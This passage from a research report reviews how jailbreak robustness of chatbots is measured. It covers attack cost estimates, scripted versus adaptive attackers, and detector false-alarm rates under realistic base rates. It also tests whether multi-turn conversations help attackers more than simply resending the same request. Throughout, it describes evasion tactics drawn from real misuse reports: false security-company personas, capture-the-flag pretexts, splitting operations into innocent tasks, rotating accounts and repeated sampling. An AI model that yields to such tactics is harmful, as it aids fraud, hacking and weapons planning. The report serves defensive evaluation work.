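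That zero may be partly due to the judge. Human reviewers found that the automated judge had missed 33% of successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48 on average, below the 54 it needs to pass. If the misses were independent, it would pass less than one time in ten. Ten attacks did pass on the older Grok 4.3, so the threshold can be reached, but the biology counts are probably too low. Judge error is less likely to explain the zeros of the two strongest models, because people who read 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models found no jailbreaks.

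The $14,000 figure depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of the model. If *n* independent candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, and the report uses this limit to calculate a minimum expected cost. Twice as many failed candidates would roughly double the figure. The figure is also the same for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on the two weaker models. A different kind of attacker might pay less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that universal jailbreaks exist even for the most advanced models.

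None of these prices includes the attacker's time, the cost of building FAR.AI's tools or the risk of losing accounts, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. Still, a cost can be compared with an attacker's resources, which is difficult with an ASR. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computation an attack needs, found that some kinds of harmful help took up to about five times as much computation to obtain as others from the same model. It also found that larger models were much better than smaller ones at resisting attacks that need a lot of computation, but little better at resisting templates that need very little. A success rate at a fixed number of queries can hide both effects.

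*The Attacker Moves Second* does not count cost against an attack. It assumes an attacker with ample computing power and holds that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim that nobody can break a defence. But the difference between $58 and $14,000 matters a lot when deciding who could misuse a chatbot, at least if the attacker is a lone individual and not a government.

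### Drawbacks of responsive attackers

A responsive attacker makes the score depend on the attacker's skill as well as the target model's safety. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A benchmark that keeps the same attacking model for two years will therefore probably show falling success rates, even if the safeguards are no better against a current attacker. Replacing the attacker solves this but makes the new scores hard to compare with the old ones. Running both attackers on the same models for one round would help to link the two sets of scores.

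These tests are also hard to repeat exactly. Belaire and colleagues report margins of about 2 to 6 points for their results on attacks against GPT-5.4-mini, so a small difference between two defences could disappear in another run. If the attacker is a company's hosted model, the test can't be run again once the company withdraws that model.

Results also go out of date quickly, as do fixed datasets. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public attacks they used because developers patch the well-known versions. They sent the companies an unredacted report before publication, so the affected developers may have blocked these attacks since. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also released newer models.

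An attacker may not need to respond to the model's replies to be strong. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained attacker that writes its whole plan in advance succeeded on an average of 80.1% of AdvBench requests across three models, more than the responsive attackers it was compared with. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a responsive attacker is a strong one. The result gives only limited support to fixed datasets, because developers can retrain this attacker against a new defence.

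### What a scripted test can support

Scripts work well for regression testing, in which a developer repeats the same test after every change to see whether anything has got worse. If the new version of a model answers a message that the old version refused, the developer has found a problem, however old the message is. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, uses public jailbreaks in roughly this way. It grades a system with and without attacks and reports the difference, as part of a repeated cycle of testing.

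Fixed tests are also reasonable for comparing models. In FAR.AI's test, the random and expert attacks produced similar rankings of the weakest combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Some agreement is unsurprising because both sets used the same building blocks, but the result suggests that even crude fixed attacks can rank weak safeguards fairly well. They are much less useful for strong safeguards, because a fixed test can't distinguish between models that resist nearly every attack, as happened with Claude-4.5 and Grok 4.1.

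A scripted test can also prove that a defence is weak. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. FAR.AI applies the same reasoning to its leaderboard, treating a failure as a clear sign of poor safeguards but not a pass as a guarantee of good ones.

A low ASR against a scripted attack doesn't justify calling a defence robust. That claim requires people or agents who know how the defence works to have made a serious effort to break it, and the developers to report what those attackers tried and what resources they used. Even then, the claim covers only attackers with similar skill and resources. The EMRA results support the claim that the four-agent defence let through fewer of those particular messages than most of its rivals, but they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who has read the paper.

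## Do generated attacks resemble what real attackers do?

An attacker who has read the paper describing a defence is the right opponent for testing whether it is secure. But most people who misuse chatbots have probably never read a paper about jailbreak defences, and a developer also needs to know how well the defence works against them. Measuring that requires test attacks that resemble the ones these people use.

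Generated attacks can resemble real ones in several ways, and researchers can check each separately. The attacks can have realistic goals, wording and length. The simulated attacker can react to a refusal as a real one would, and come back with a new account. A test can also contain a realistic share of hostile conversations, which matters for defences that try to detect them. A dataset can do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest.

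### Records of real misuse

WildChat is a large public record of about a million conversations, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their messages. Nobody had asked these users to test anything, but anyone planning a serious crime had a good reason to go elsewhere, since their messages would be shared. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their collection is a good guide to which jailbreaks were circulating, but not to who used them or for what purpose.

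Developers know more about serious misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers include suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and people with political motives. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so the report's page counts (37 on cyber operations, four on scams and fraud) don't show how common each kind of misuse is. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish similar reports and presumably also prefer striking cases.

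These reports cover only attackers who were caught. Context-building attacks are harder to spot than famous jailbreaks, so the reports probably contain too few of them, and their absence is weak evidence that real attackers don't use them. Developers also have no record of people who run a model on their own computers. Companies publish little of what attackers typed. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the Anthropic report includes only snippets of prompts, so outsiders can't measure how closely a generated conversation matches a real one.

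### Goals and wording

A typical base request is for one self-contained thing, such as a piece of malware or instructions for a weapon. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's report were working on whole projects, such as a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users or surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Much of the work in such projects is ordinary programming and writing, which a chatbot has little reason to refuse if it sees only one piece. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. If so, a benchmark needs plenty of routine fraud and hacking as well as rare disasters.

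Even when the potential harm is a rare disaster, real requests can look different from generated ones. Ortutay describes a request that Anthropic blocked for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. A generated dataset is more likely to contain a question about how to make a biological weapon. The grant application is also harder to judge, because real scientists apply for grants for risky research.

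In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran a test closer to a real project, described in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO staff covertly tried to get complete plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from four chatbots. Each chatbot produced feasible plans in under 12 hours, with details such as targets and timing. The testers were investigators, not criminals, but a feasible plan is closer to what an attacker needs than a single reply that a judge marks as harmful.

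The choice of goals also affects the score. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A benchmark with more biological misuse goals would make the same model look safer.

The records partly support the use of scripted templates. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google's Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who copied public jailbreak prompts, made small changes to the final instruction and failed to get past Gemini's safeguards. EMRA's old templates imitate such attackers fairly well, but these attacks are easy to stop, so a good result against them is not very impressive.

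More successful attackers often used a cover story. Another Anthropic report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Generated datasets include such attacks. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Hu, Salih and colleagues trained a detector on 48,339 attacks, about half of which used false personas and similar disguises. But a real penetration tester might send the same messages as the spies, and if every such conversation is labeled as an attack, a detector trained on the data would learn to block legitimate work.

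### Length, refusals and new accounts

The builder of a generated dataset usually decides how long its conversations will be. MultiBreak's scripts have two to six turns, and both templates in *Automating Deception* have five. WildChat conversations average about two and a half turns, but most are harmless, so the figure is a poor guide to the length of attacks. The threat reports describe operations that lasted weeks or months, but give little information about the length of each conversation.

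Counting turns makes even less sense when the attacker uses an agent. In the espionage campaign, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has since found attackers using automated hacking frameworks originally designed for red teaming. Most messages in such an operation pass between a program and a model. None of the datasets discussed so far imitates this well, although Gray Swan's agent scenarios come closer than the chat datasets.

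In EMRA, an attacker who is refused asks again in different words, and the records partly support this. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes an attacker with links to China whom Gemini refused to help with hacking. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, and Gemini helped. After that, the attacker used the same pretext for other requests. EMRA includes changes of pretext but not the reuse of one that worked.

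Generated attackers also rarely give up. Hu and colleagues' training set has 4,657 conversations in which a refused attacker keeps rephrasing until the model complies. A real attacker might lose interest, do the work by hand or try another chatbot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that an attacker will probably try several models, which makes the weakest available model especially important.

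The NCSC's findings suggest that many attackers do look for an easier route. According to Martin, the NCSC attributes attackers' falling costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Someone who runs an open model can remove its filters or retrain it, so they may not need a jailbreak. If they do, one may be easy to find. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attacks on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Old templates are therefore a weak test of GPT-5 but may be a realistic test of the models many attackers use.

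Resold access gives attackers a different advantage. The model may still refuse, but they are risking a reseller's account or a stolen one, so they have less to lose from repeated attempts. Microsoft describes such a business in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). The group used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services, altered what the services would do and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden images. A low ASR on a leading closed model may therefore mean that attackers will go elsewhere, which helps that model's developer but does less to protect the attackers' victims.

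Attackers also spread their work over several accounts. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), a malware developer opened accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. The four-agent defence's record of the attack would have been empty at the start of each new account. Only the provider could have connected the accounts, for example through payment details or similarities in the code. A benchmark made of separate episodes can't test the ability to make such connections.

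Better evidence about persistence comes from people who want to be seen. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had kept improving jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each over 12 days, and those who broke at least one model averaged about 133 successful breaks. Prize money encourages such effort, so criminals may well be less persistent. But the contest shows how much a determined attacker can differ from a typical one, and a dataset with one conversation per request describes neither very well.

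Language models are also not very good at imitating people, which is a problem for tests with simulated users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a small model on real users' messages and had it play the user in coding and maths conversations. GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant was 74.6% when an ordinary chatbot played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model did. They also found that better assistants were worse at imitating users. The simulated users had harmless tasks, and there seems to be no similar study of attackers. Real attackers may be vaguer and clumsier than simulated ones, or more inventive, so simulated attacks could succeed more or less often than real ones.

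### Real tactics in WildJailbreak

WildJailbreak is an attempt to make generated attacks more realistic by starting from real chats (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024). The researchers used a language model to extract jailbreak tactics from users' messages in public chat logs, including WildChat, and grouped the tactics into about 5,700 clusters. They then asked a language model to combine a plain harmful request with several tactics in a new prompt. They filtered out prompts that had drifted off the subject or were no longer harmful.

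The finished dataset has 262,000 prompts with replies. It includes harmless prompts that use the same tactics as the attacks, so a model trained on it is less likely to learn to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak. This is an advantage over EMRA and MultiBreak, which contain only attacks.

However, only the tactics come from users. A model combined them and wrote the final wording, and researchers chose the range of harmful topics. The label "in the wild" can therefore cover prompts that are very different from what users wrote. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) paired each of 912 strategies from WildJailbreak with each of 125 harmful requests to get 114,000 prompts, and real users had probably never tried most of these pairings. The tactics also date from 2024 or earlier, so they are ageing just as EMRA's templates are.

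WildJailbreak's prompts are single messages, so they contain no information about the order of turns or how users react to a refusal. When Belaire and colleagues turned some of them into conversations, a language model had to invent both. It would be more useful to mine whole conversations and record what users did after each refusal. Without publishing private chats, developers could report how many users continue after a first refusal, how many messages those users send, and how often banned users return. A benchmark could then match these numbers.

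### The share of hostile conversations

An attack success rate covers only attacks, so the share of conversations that are hostile doesn't affect it. That share does greatly affect how many of a defence's alarms are correct. Li and colleagues tested their four-agent defence on a set that was half adversarial and half harmless. It caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless items, so about 92% of its alarms were correct. They write that "no adversarial attempts evade detection", but by their own figures 2% did.

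Real traffic is nothing like half hostile. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a provider handles 100,000 conversations. The defence would catch 98 of the 100 attacks, but it would also flag 8,991 of the 99,900 harmless conversations. Only about 1% of its alarms would be right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of conversations that are hostile, *r* is the share of attacks caught and *f* is the share of harmless conversations flagged. Axelsson made the same point about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

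Hu and colleagues work at Zscaler, a security company, and published their detection benchmark in June 2026. It has 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 (41.7%) are attacks. Their detector first summarises each turn separately and then looks for patterns across the summaries. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the alternatives they tried, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The table applies the formula to both defences, assuming that their error rates would stay the same:

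| Share of conversations that are hostile | Alarms that are right, four-agent defence | Alarms that are right, Hu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.6% | 97.0% |
| 41.7% | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9% | 24.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A test needs many attacks to measure how many the detector catches. If only one conversation in 1,000 were hostile, Hu and colleagues' benchmark would contain about 14 attacks, which is far too few. But it would be a mistake to apply the 95.9% figure to a real service. Researchers could help readers avoid this mistake by publishing a table like the one above, which requires no new experiments.

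One in 1,000 is only an illustration, since outsiders don't know the real share of attacks. At that share, even a detector that caught every attack could flag only about one harmless conversation in 1,000 if half its alarms were to be right. The four-agent defence flags 90 times as many. A false alarm does little harm if the provider only looks more closely at the conversation. But if the defence responds with a decoy, an innocent user gets a convincing but useless answer and may not notice, which is arguably worse than a refusal.

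A provider can reduce false alarms by looking at accounts instead of single conversations. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user would have about a 2 in 100,000 chance of triggering Hu and colleagues' detector in three conversations in a row. They won't be fully independent, because a security researcher or crime novelist will keep triggering it. The attacker who used each account for one conversation would also escape this check.

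### Whether safety rankings agree

If a benchmark measures something that matters outside the test, other tests should at least rank the same models in a similar order. The newest test to compare against is the Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. One of the four derives from FORTRESS, which Scale Labs describes as 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts.

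The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open models locally without separate safety filters. Leaving out the filters is sensible given the NCSC's findings, because an attacker who downloads a model is unlikely to install them.

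Some disagreement between the tests would be reasonable, because a model that refuses too much could do very well on Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's tests but lose points on the Safety Index. The tests also aren't fully independent, since Gray Swan supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis launched with its index.

There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of all three on the same models. Gray Swan's three scores quoted earlier are for models released in November 2026, while FAR.AI ran its test in July. Gray Swan has tested 54 models for chemical misuse and the Safety Index covers 56, so those two could be usefully compared. FAR.AI's four models are too few for a useful comparison. It found no difference between its top two, so a random ranking of the four would agree with FAR.AI's about one time in 12.

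Comparing developers is a rougher check, although the models differ from test to test. Future of Life Institute (2025) gives results from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that includes HarmBench. The aiXamine scores are for its responsive attacker.

| Test | Better scores are | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, from Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | higher | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
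| aiXamine, 2026 | higher | 96.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | higher | over $14,000 | over $14,000 | under $300 | $58 |
| Gray Swan, chemical misuse, November 2026 | lower | – | 1.4% and 2.3% | 5.7% | – |

OpenAI is ahead of Google in all four tests, and Anthropic is ahead of Google and xAI in all three that include it. That is fairly good agreement for tests with such different methods. They agree less about the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, and of Google and xAI. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 High in third place, behind two Claude models. An earlier version, Grok 4.5, did worst in FAR.AI's test, so xAI may have improved its safeguards, or the two tests may measure different things.

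The choice of test within a benchmark also matters. On AnthropicRedTeam, another part of HELM Safety, the six models score between 0.96 and 1.00, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first. A buyer who looked only at that test would see almost no difference between models that are far apart on HarmBench. Conley and Chang suggest that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. GPT-5.4 exceeded that threshold in their own test, with a gap of 22 points.

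Agreement between benchmarks is only indirect evidence that they reflect real attacks, because they could all miss what criminals do. To test this directly, researchers could check whether models with better scores are misused less, after adjusting for their popularity and the quality of monitoring. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its output. Claude Fable 5 also resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test. This is consistent with the scores predicting misuse, but the attackers may have preferred cheaper or more familiar models, and any who succeeded with Fable may have avoided detection.

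### The DARPA intrusion data

Computer security researchers have already argued at length about simulated attacks. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real network traffic contains private information, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and launched attacks in it. Other researchers used the data for many years because they had few alternatives.

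In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) complained that the laboratory had published very little about how it had checked the simulated traffic against real traffic. Without such a check, nobody could tell what a detector's false alarm rate would be on a real network. He also questioned the choice and mix of attacks. Almost the same complaints apply to a generated jailbreak dataset whose builders compare it only with other datasets.

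Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the 1999 data with traffic from a university server and found artefacts that could give attacks away. The clearest was in a counter that limits how many times computers can pass a packet on. It was often 126 or 253 in hostile traffic but 127 or 254 in most ordinary traffic, probably because the attacks came from different machines in the simulation. A detector could use this number to catch attacks without recognising anything harmful about them. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, the five detection methods they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

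Hu and colleagues' benchmark could have a similar problem. They generated about 55% of its attacks and took the rest from research datasets, including 802 from Red Queen. They call the outside sources "ecologically valid" and describe them as attacks that people had tried against deployed systems, but that description doesn't fit Red Queen's machine-written templates. About 42% of the harmless conversations come from WildChat and ShareGPT, which collect real users' chats. A detector could therefore classify some conversations correctly by recognizing that a person wrote the messages. WildChat also contains real jailbreak attempts, and any that remained in the benchmark would count as harmless.

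Hu and colleagues reduced the risk by including harmless machine-written conversations. They also removed test conversations that shared opening or closing turns with the training data, although this doesn't remove a generator's habits of style. Their published results don't show whether the detector relies on those habits. Its false alarm rate of 2.8% means about 230 false alarms. If all of them fell on the 1,246 harmless conversations that the team generated, the rate there would be about 18%, and the detector would be relying heavily on style or structure. It would also have raised no false alarms on real users, which would be good for a provider. Publishing the false alarm rate for each source would settle the question, and adding attacks written by real users to the test would show how many the detector misses.

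## Do extra turns add anything beyond extra tries?

A benchmark can copy the length of real conversations without showing that the length helps the attacker. Extra turns may help because earlier ones build up context that weakens the model's resistance. But each turn may also be just another chance to succeed, in which case an attacker could do as well by resending the plain request. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this second explanation, since they found that attack success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker is allowed to do.

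The answer matters for defence. If extra turns are only extra tries, a provider could prevent many attacks by limiting how often someone can repeat a refused request. That limit would prevent far fewer if the conversation builds up a harmful context, and the provider would then have to judge the whole conversation.

### The chance of at least one success

If a request succeeds with probability *p* each time, *K* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. That gives the formula from the start of this report for the chance of at least one success:

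1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of jailbreaking the model, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% after five tries and 39% after 50, even though the model is no easier to jailbreak on the last try than on the first.

As in the EMRA calculation, the formula gives too high a figure when successes cluster in the easier requests. If ten requests out of 100 each have a 10% chance of success per try and the other 90 have none, the average chance is still 1%, but the attacker can't succeed on more than ten requests, however many tries they make.

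*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) analyzes a smoother version, in which the requests' chances of being answered on each try follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After many tries, *N*, the share of requests still unanswered is roughly proportional to *N*^−α, where α is smaller when more requests have a chance near zero. If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many tries. If every request had the same chance, the share would shrink much faster, by a constant factor with each try.

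The results in *MultiBreak* show the same slowdown. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scripts succeeded against the DeepSeek model 26.6% of the time on the first try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten. The simple formula predicts 79% within five and 95% within ten. Each try replayed the same script, so the increase came entirely from repetition, not from longer conversations.

### Resending the plain request

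Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 requests, unchanged, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model from 2023. The requests came from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. For 83% of them, at least one reply counted as a success. That is close to the 88% that the best jailbreak reached on this model in the earlier comparison, with about 50 tries, and higher than most of the other methods, which were below 60%.

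This is limited evidence, partly because the two figures come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies. The researchers also set the temperature to 2.0, which made the replies unusually random. Many of the requests weren't really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and in the earlier comparison Llama 2 answered 31% of them at the first try. The jailbreaks were all single prompts, so the experiment doesn't test conversations directly. The model dates from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how current models respond to repetition.

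A related experiment on the larger Llama 2 13B shows why temperature matters. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

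Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the same idea on 50 requests from AdvBench, which are more clearly harmful. They also used Llama 2 7B, but at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. A single plain try succeeded on none of the requests. After 100 tries each, the ASR was 50% when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing, and 100% when replies were checked only for refusal phrases.

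By the stricter judge, none of the eight jailbreak methods in the study had an ASR above 30% on this model. Asking 100 times was therefore more effective than any of them, though none of them drew more than 25 replies per request. The 50% may be somewhat too high, because some replies were incoherent or off topic, and a judge that scores 100 replies has many chances to label a harmless one harmful.

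### Success rates by number of turns

These experiments show that repetition is powerful, but they don't rule out that conversation adds to its effect, and *MultiBreak* reports evidence that it does. The researchers grouped its scripts by length, from two to six turns, and compared each group with single prompts for the same harmful requests. The scripts had a higher ASR than the single prompts, and the gap grew with the number of turns. For the kinds of request that succeeded least often as single prompts, six-turn scripts raised the ASR by as much as 44.8 percentage points.

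The comparison isn't fair, though. A different attack generator wrote the single prompts, so the gap may reflect a difference in quality between the two generators. The scripts were also selected because they had succeeded, while the single prompts apparently were not. Each length group contains different requests too, so the six-turn group may have easier ones. The 44.8-point figure comes from only the five categories where single prompts had done worst. Some of those categories probably scored low by chance and would have improved in any second test.

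The experiment with 50 unfamiliar requests, mentioned earlier, avoids most of the selection. It also compared the original prompts with scripts of two lengths:

| Target model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean | 10.0% | 17.5% | 16.5% |

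The scripts did better than the original prompts, but longer scripts did no better than shorter ones. The scripts' advantage over the prompts could still come from the writing, since models trained to attack wrote the scripts and the single prompts were plain requests from an older dataset. It is also hard to tell why longer scripts did no better, because the generators had trained mostly on scripts of two to six turns and may just be worse at writing longer ones. With 50 requests, an ASR of 8% is only four successes, so differences of a few points mean very little.

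### Cisco's paired test

Conley and Chang tested newer and stronger models. They tried 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks on each of their 15 closed models. The success rates for single prompts and multi-turn attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points on eight models. The multi-turn rate was higher on five of those and lower on three.

Conley and Chang don't report matching the two tests for number of messages or for base requests, and they call the design "comparative rather than causal". A single prompt got one reply, while a multi-turn attacker could adapt over several turns. Some of the increase could therefore come from extra tries. The formula gives a rough idea of how many it would take. The last column below is the number of independent single prompts that would produce the conversation rate, if every prompt had the same chance of success:

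| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | none |

Most of these numbers are small enough that a few turns could supply the extra tries. The prompts surely varied in difficulty, which would make the numbers larger. Even so, five of these seven results could still be mainly due to having about five to ten chances instead of one.

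Extra tries can't explain everything in the table, however. They can never lower a success rate, so something else must have caused the fall for Nova 2 Lite. Perhaps the conversations used attacks that Amazon's models resist, or perhaps earlier messages made the model more likely to refuse. Extra tries also don't fully explain the change in the models' ranking. If every model faced the same number of equally difficult tries, the model with the highest single-prompt rate would also have the highest rate after ten tries. The order can change if one model's failures cluster in a few requests and another's are spread out, or if the two tests contain different kinds of attack. Conley and Chang's data don't separate these possibilities from a true effect of the conversation.

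Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the report, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings can inform its product AI Defense. That is a reason to check the design carefully, though Conley and Chang did publish the Amazon results, which don't fit a simple claim that models' safeguards fail in conversation.

### Removing the earlier messages

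A more direct approach is to test whether a successful conversation still works without its opening. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) did this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* with two automated attacks of up to five turns on Llama models. They removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, word for word, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages needed to match the attack's original score.

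On average, the attacks needed about half their messages. In two-turn attacks, the final message alone was enough in 54% of cases for one method and 64% for the other (calculated from the published averages). A larger test of one method produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, which needed about 2.6 messages on average.

This result is evidence against the idea that every turn adds something essential, but it doesn't show that history is useless. If it were, the last message would usually have been enough, and the five-turn average would have been much closer to one. The method also tends to underestimate the horizon. Wei and colleagues test the last message, the last two and so on, and take the shortest sequence that works. Because the model's replies vary, each short sequence they test is another chance to succeed by luck. They suggest repeating the replays for more reliable estimates.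 It would also help to replay the full conversation equally often, because some attacks that worked once would probably fail the second time even in full.

Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to find the later messages. A third explanation for the success of long conversations is therefore that the attacker may learn from the extra turns, even if those turns have no effect on the model. A red teamer who finds out in the first three turns which words trigger a refusal can write a better fourth message, which might then work in a new conversation. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that human red teamers' conversations keep much of their effect when condensed into a single prompt. This fits the third explanation quite well, although the single prompt still contains material from the whole conversation.

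### Changing what comes before a request

The cleanest evidence that earlier turns matter comes from outside jailbreak research. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests a persuasion technique from social psychology, in which someone asks for too much, gets refused and then asks for what they wanted. The experiment sent the same final request to nine models under four conditions: with nothing before it, after a larger version that the model had refused, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a refused request on another topic. Only the final reply counted, so no condition got an extra chance to succeed.

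Each model received each of the 60 final requests ten times per condition. The requests were mild, each asking the model to name one real institution of some type that deserved a particular criticism. An attacker with two messages could use both to ask directly, so the third column below gives an upper limit for doing that, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked directly twice, at most | After a refused larger request | After a harmless question |
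|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 50.0% | 65.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 12.6% | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 50.7% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 83.0% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
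| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 26.4% | 12.0% | 3.7% |

On the three Opus models, the refused request helped more than a second direct try could have, at least for the requests tested. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker would have done better by asking once than by using the same technique. On all nine models, the refused request on another topic had less effect than the related one, so the content of the history matters as well as the refusal.

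The harmless question is perhaps more relevant to context-building attacks, which usually begin with something innocent. It lowered compliance on every model, by about 18 percentage points on average. This shows that an innocent opening doesn't always help the attacker, but it doesn't refute the idea that context can weaken a model, because one neutral question is much cruder than a planned build-up.

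It is doubtful how far these results apply to serious misuse. Jordan also tried the technique on six models with refused requests from public benchmarks, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. The large gains may therefore be limited to requests for an opinion, which most jailbreak benchmarks don't test.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

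The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would give every attacker the same number of calls to the target model, say 20 per base request, and use the same requests and judge throughout. Only the history would change:

| Condition | What the target model receives | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | the plain request, in a new conversation each time | nothing |
| History erased | only the attacker's latest message | all earlier messages and replies |
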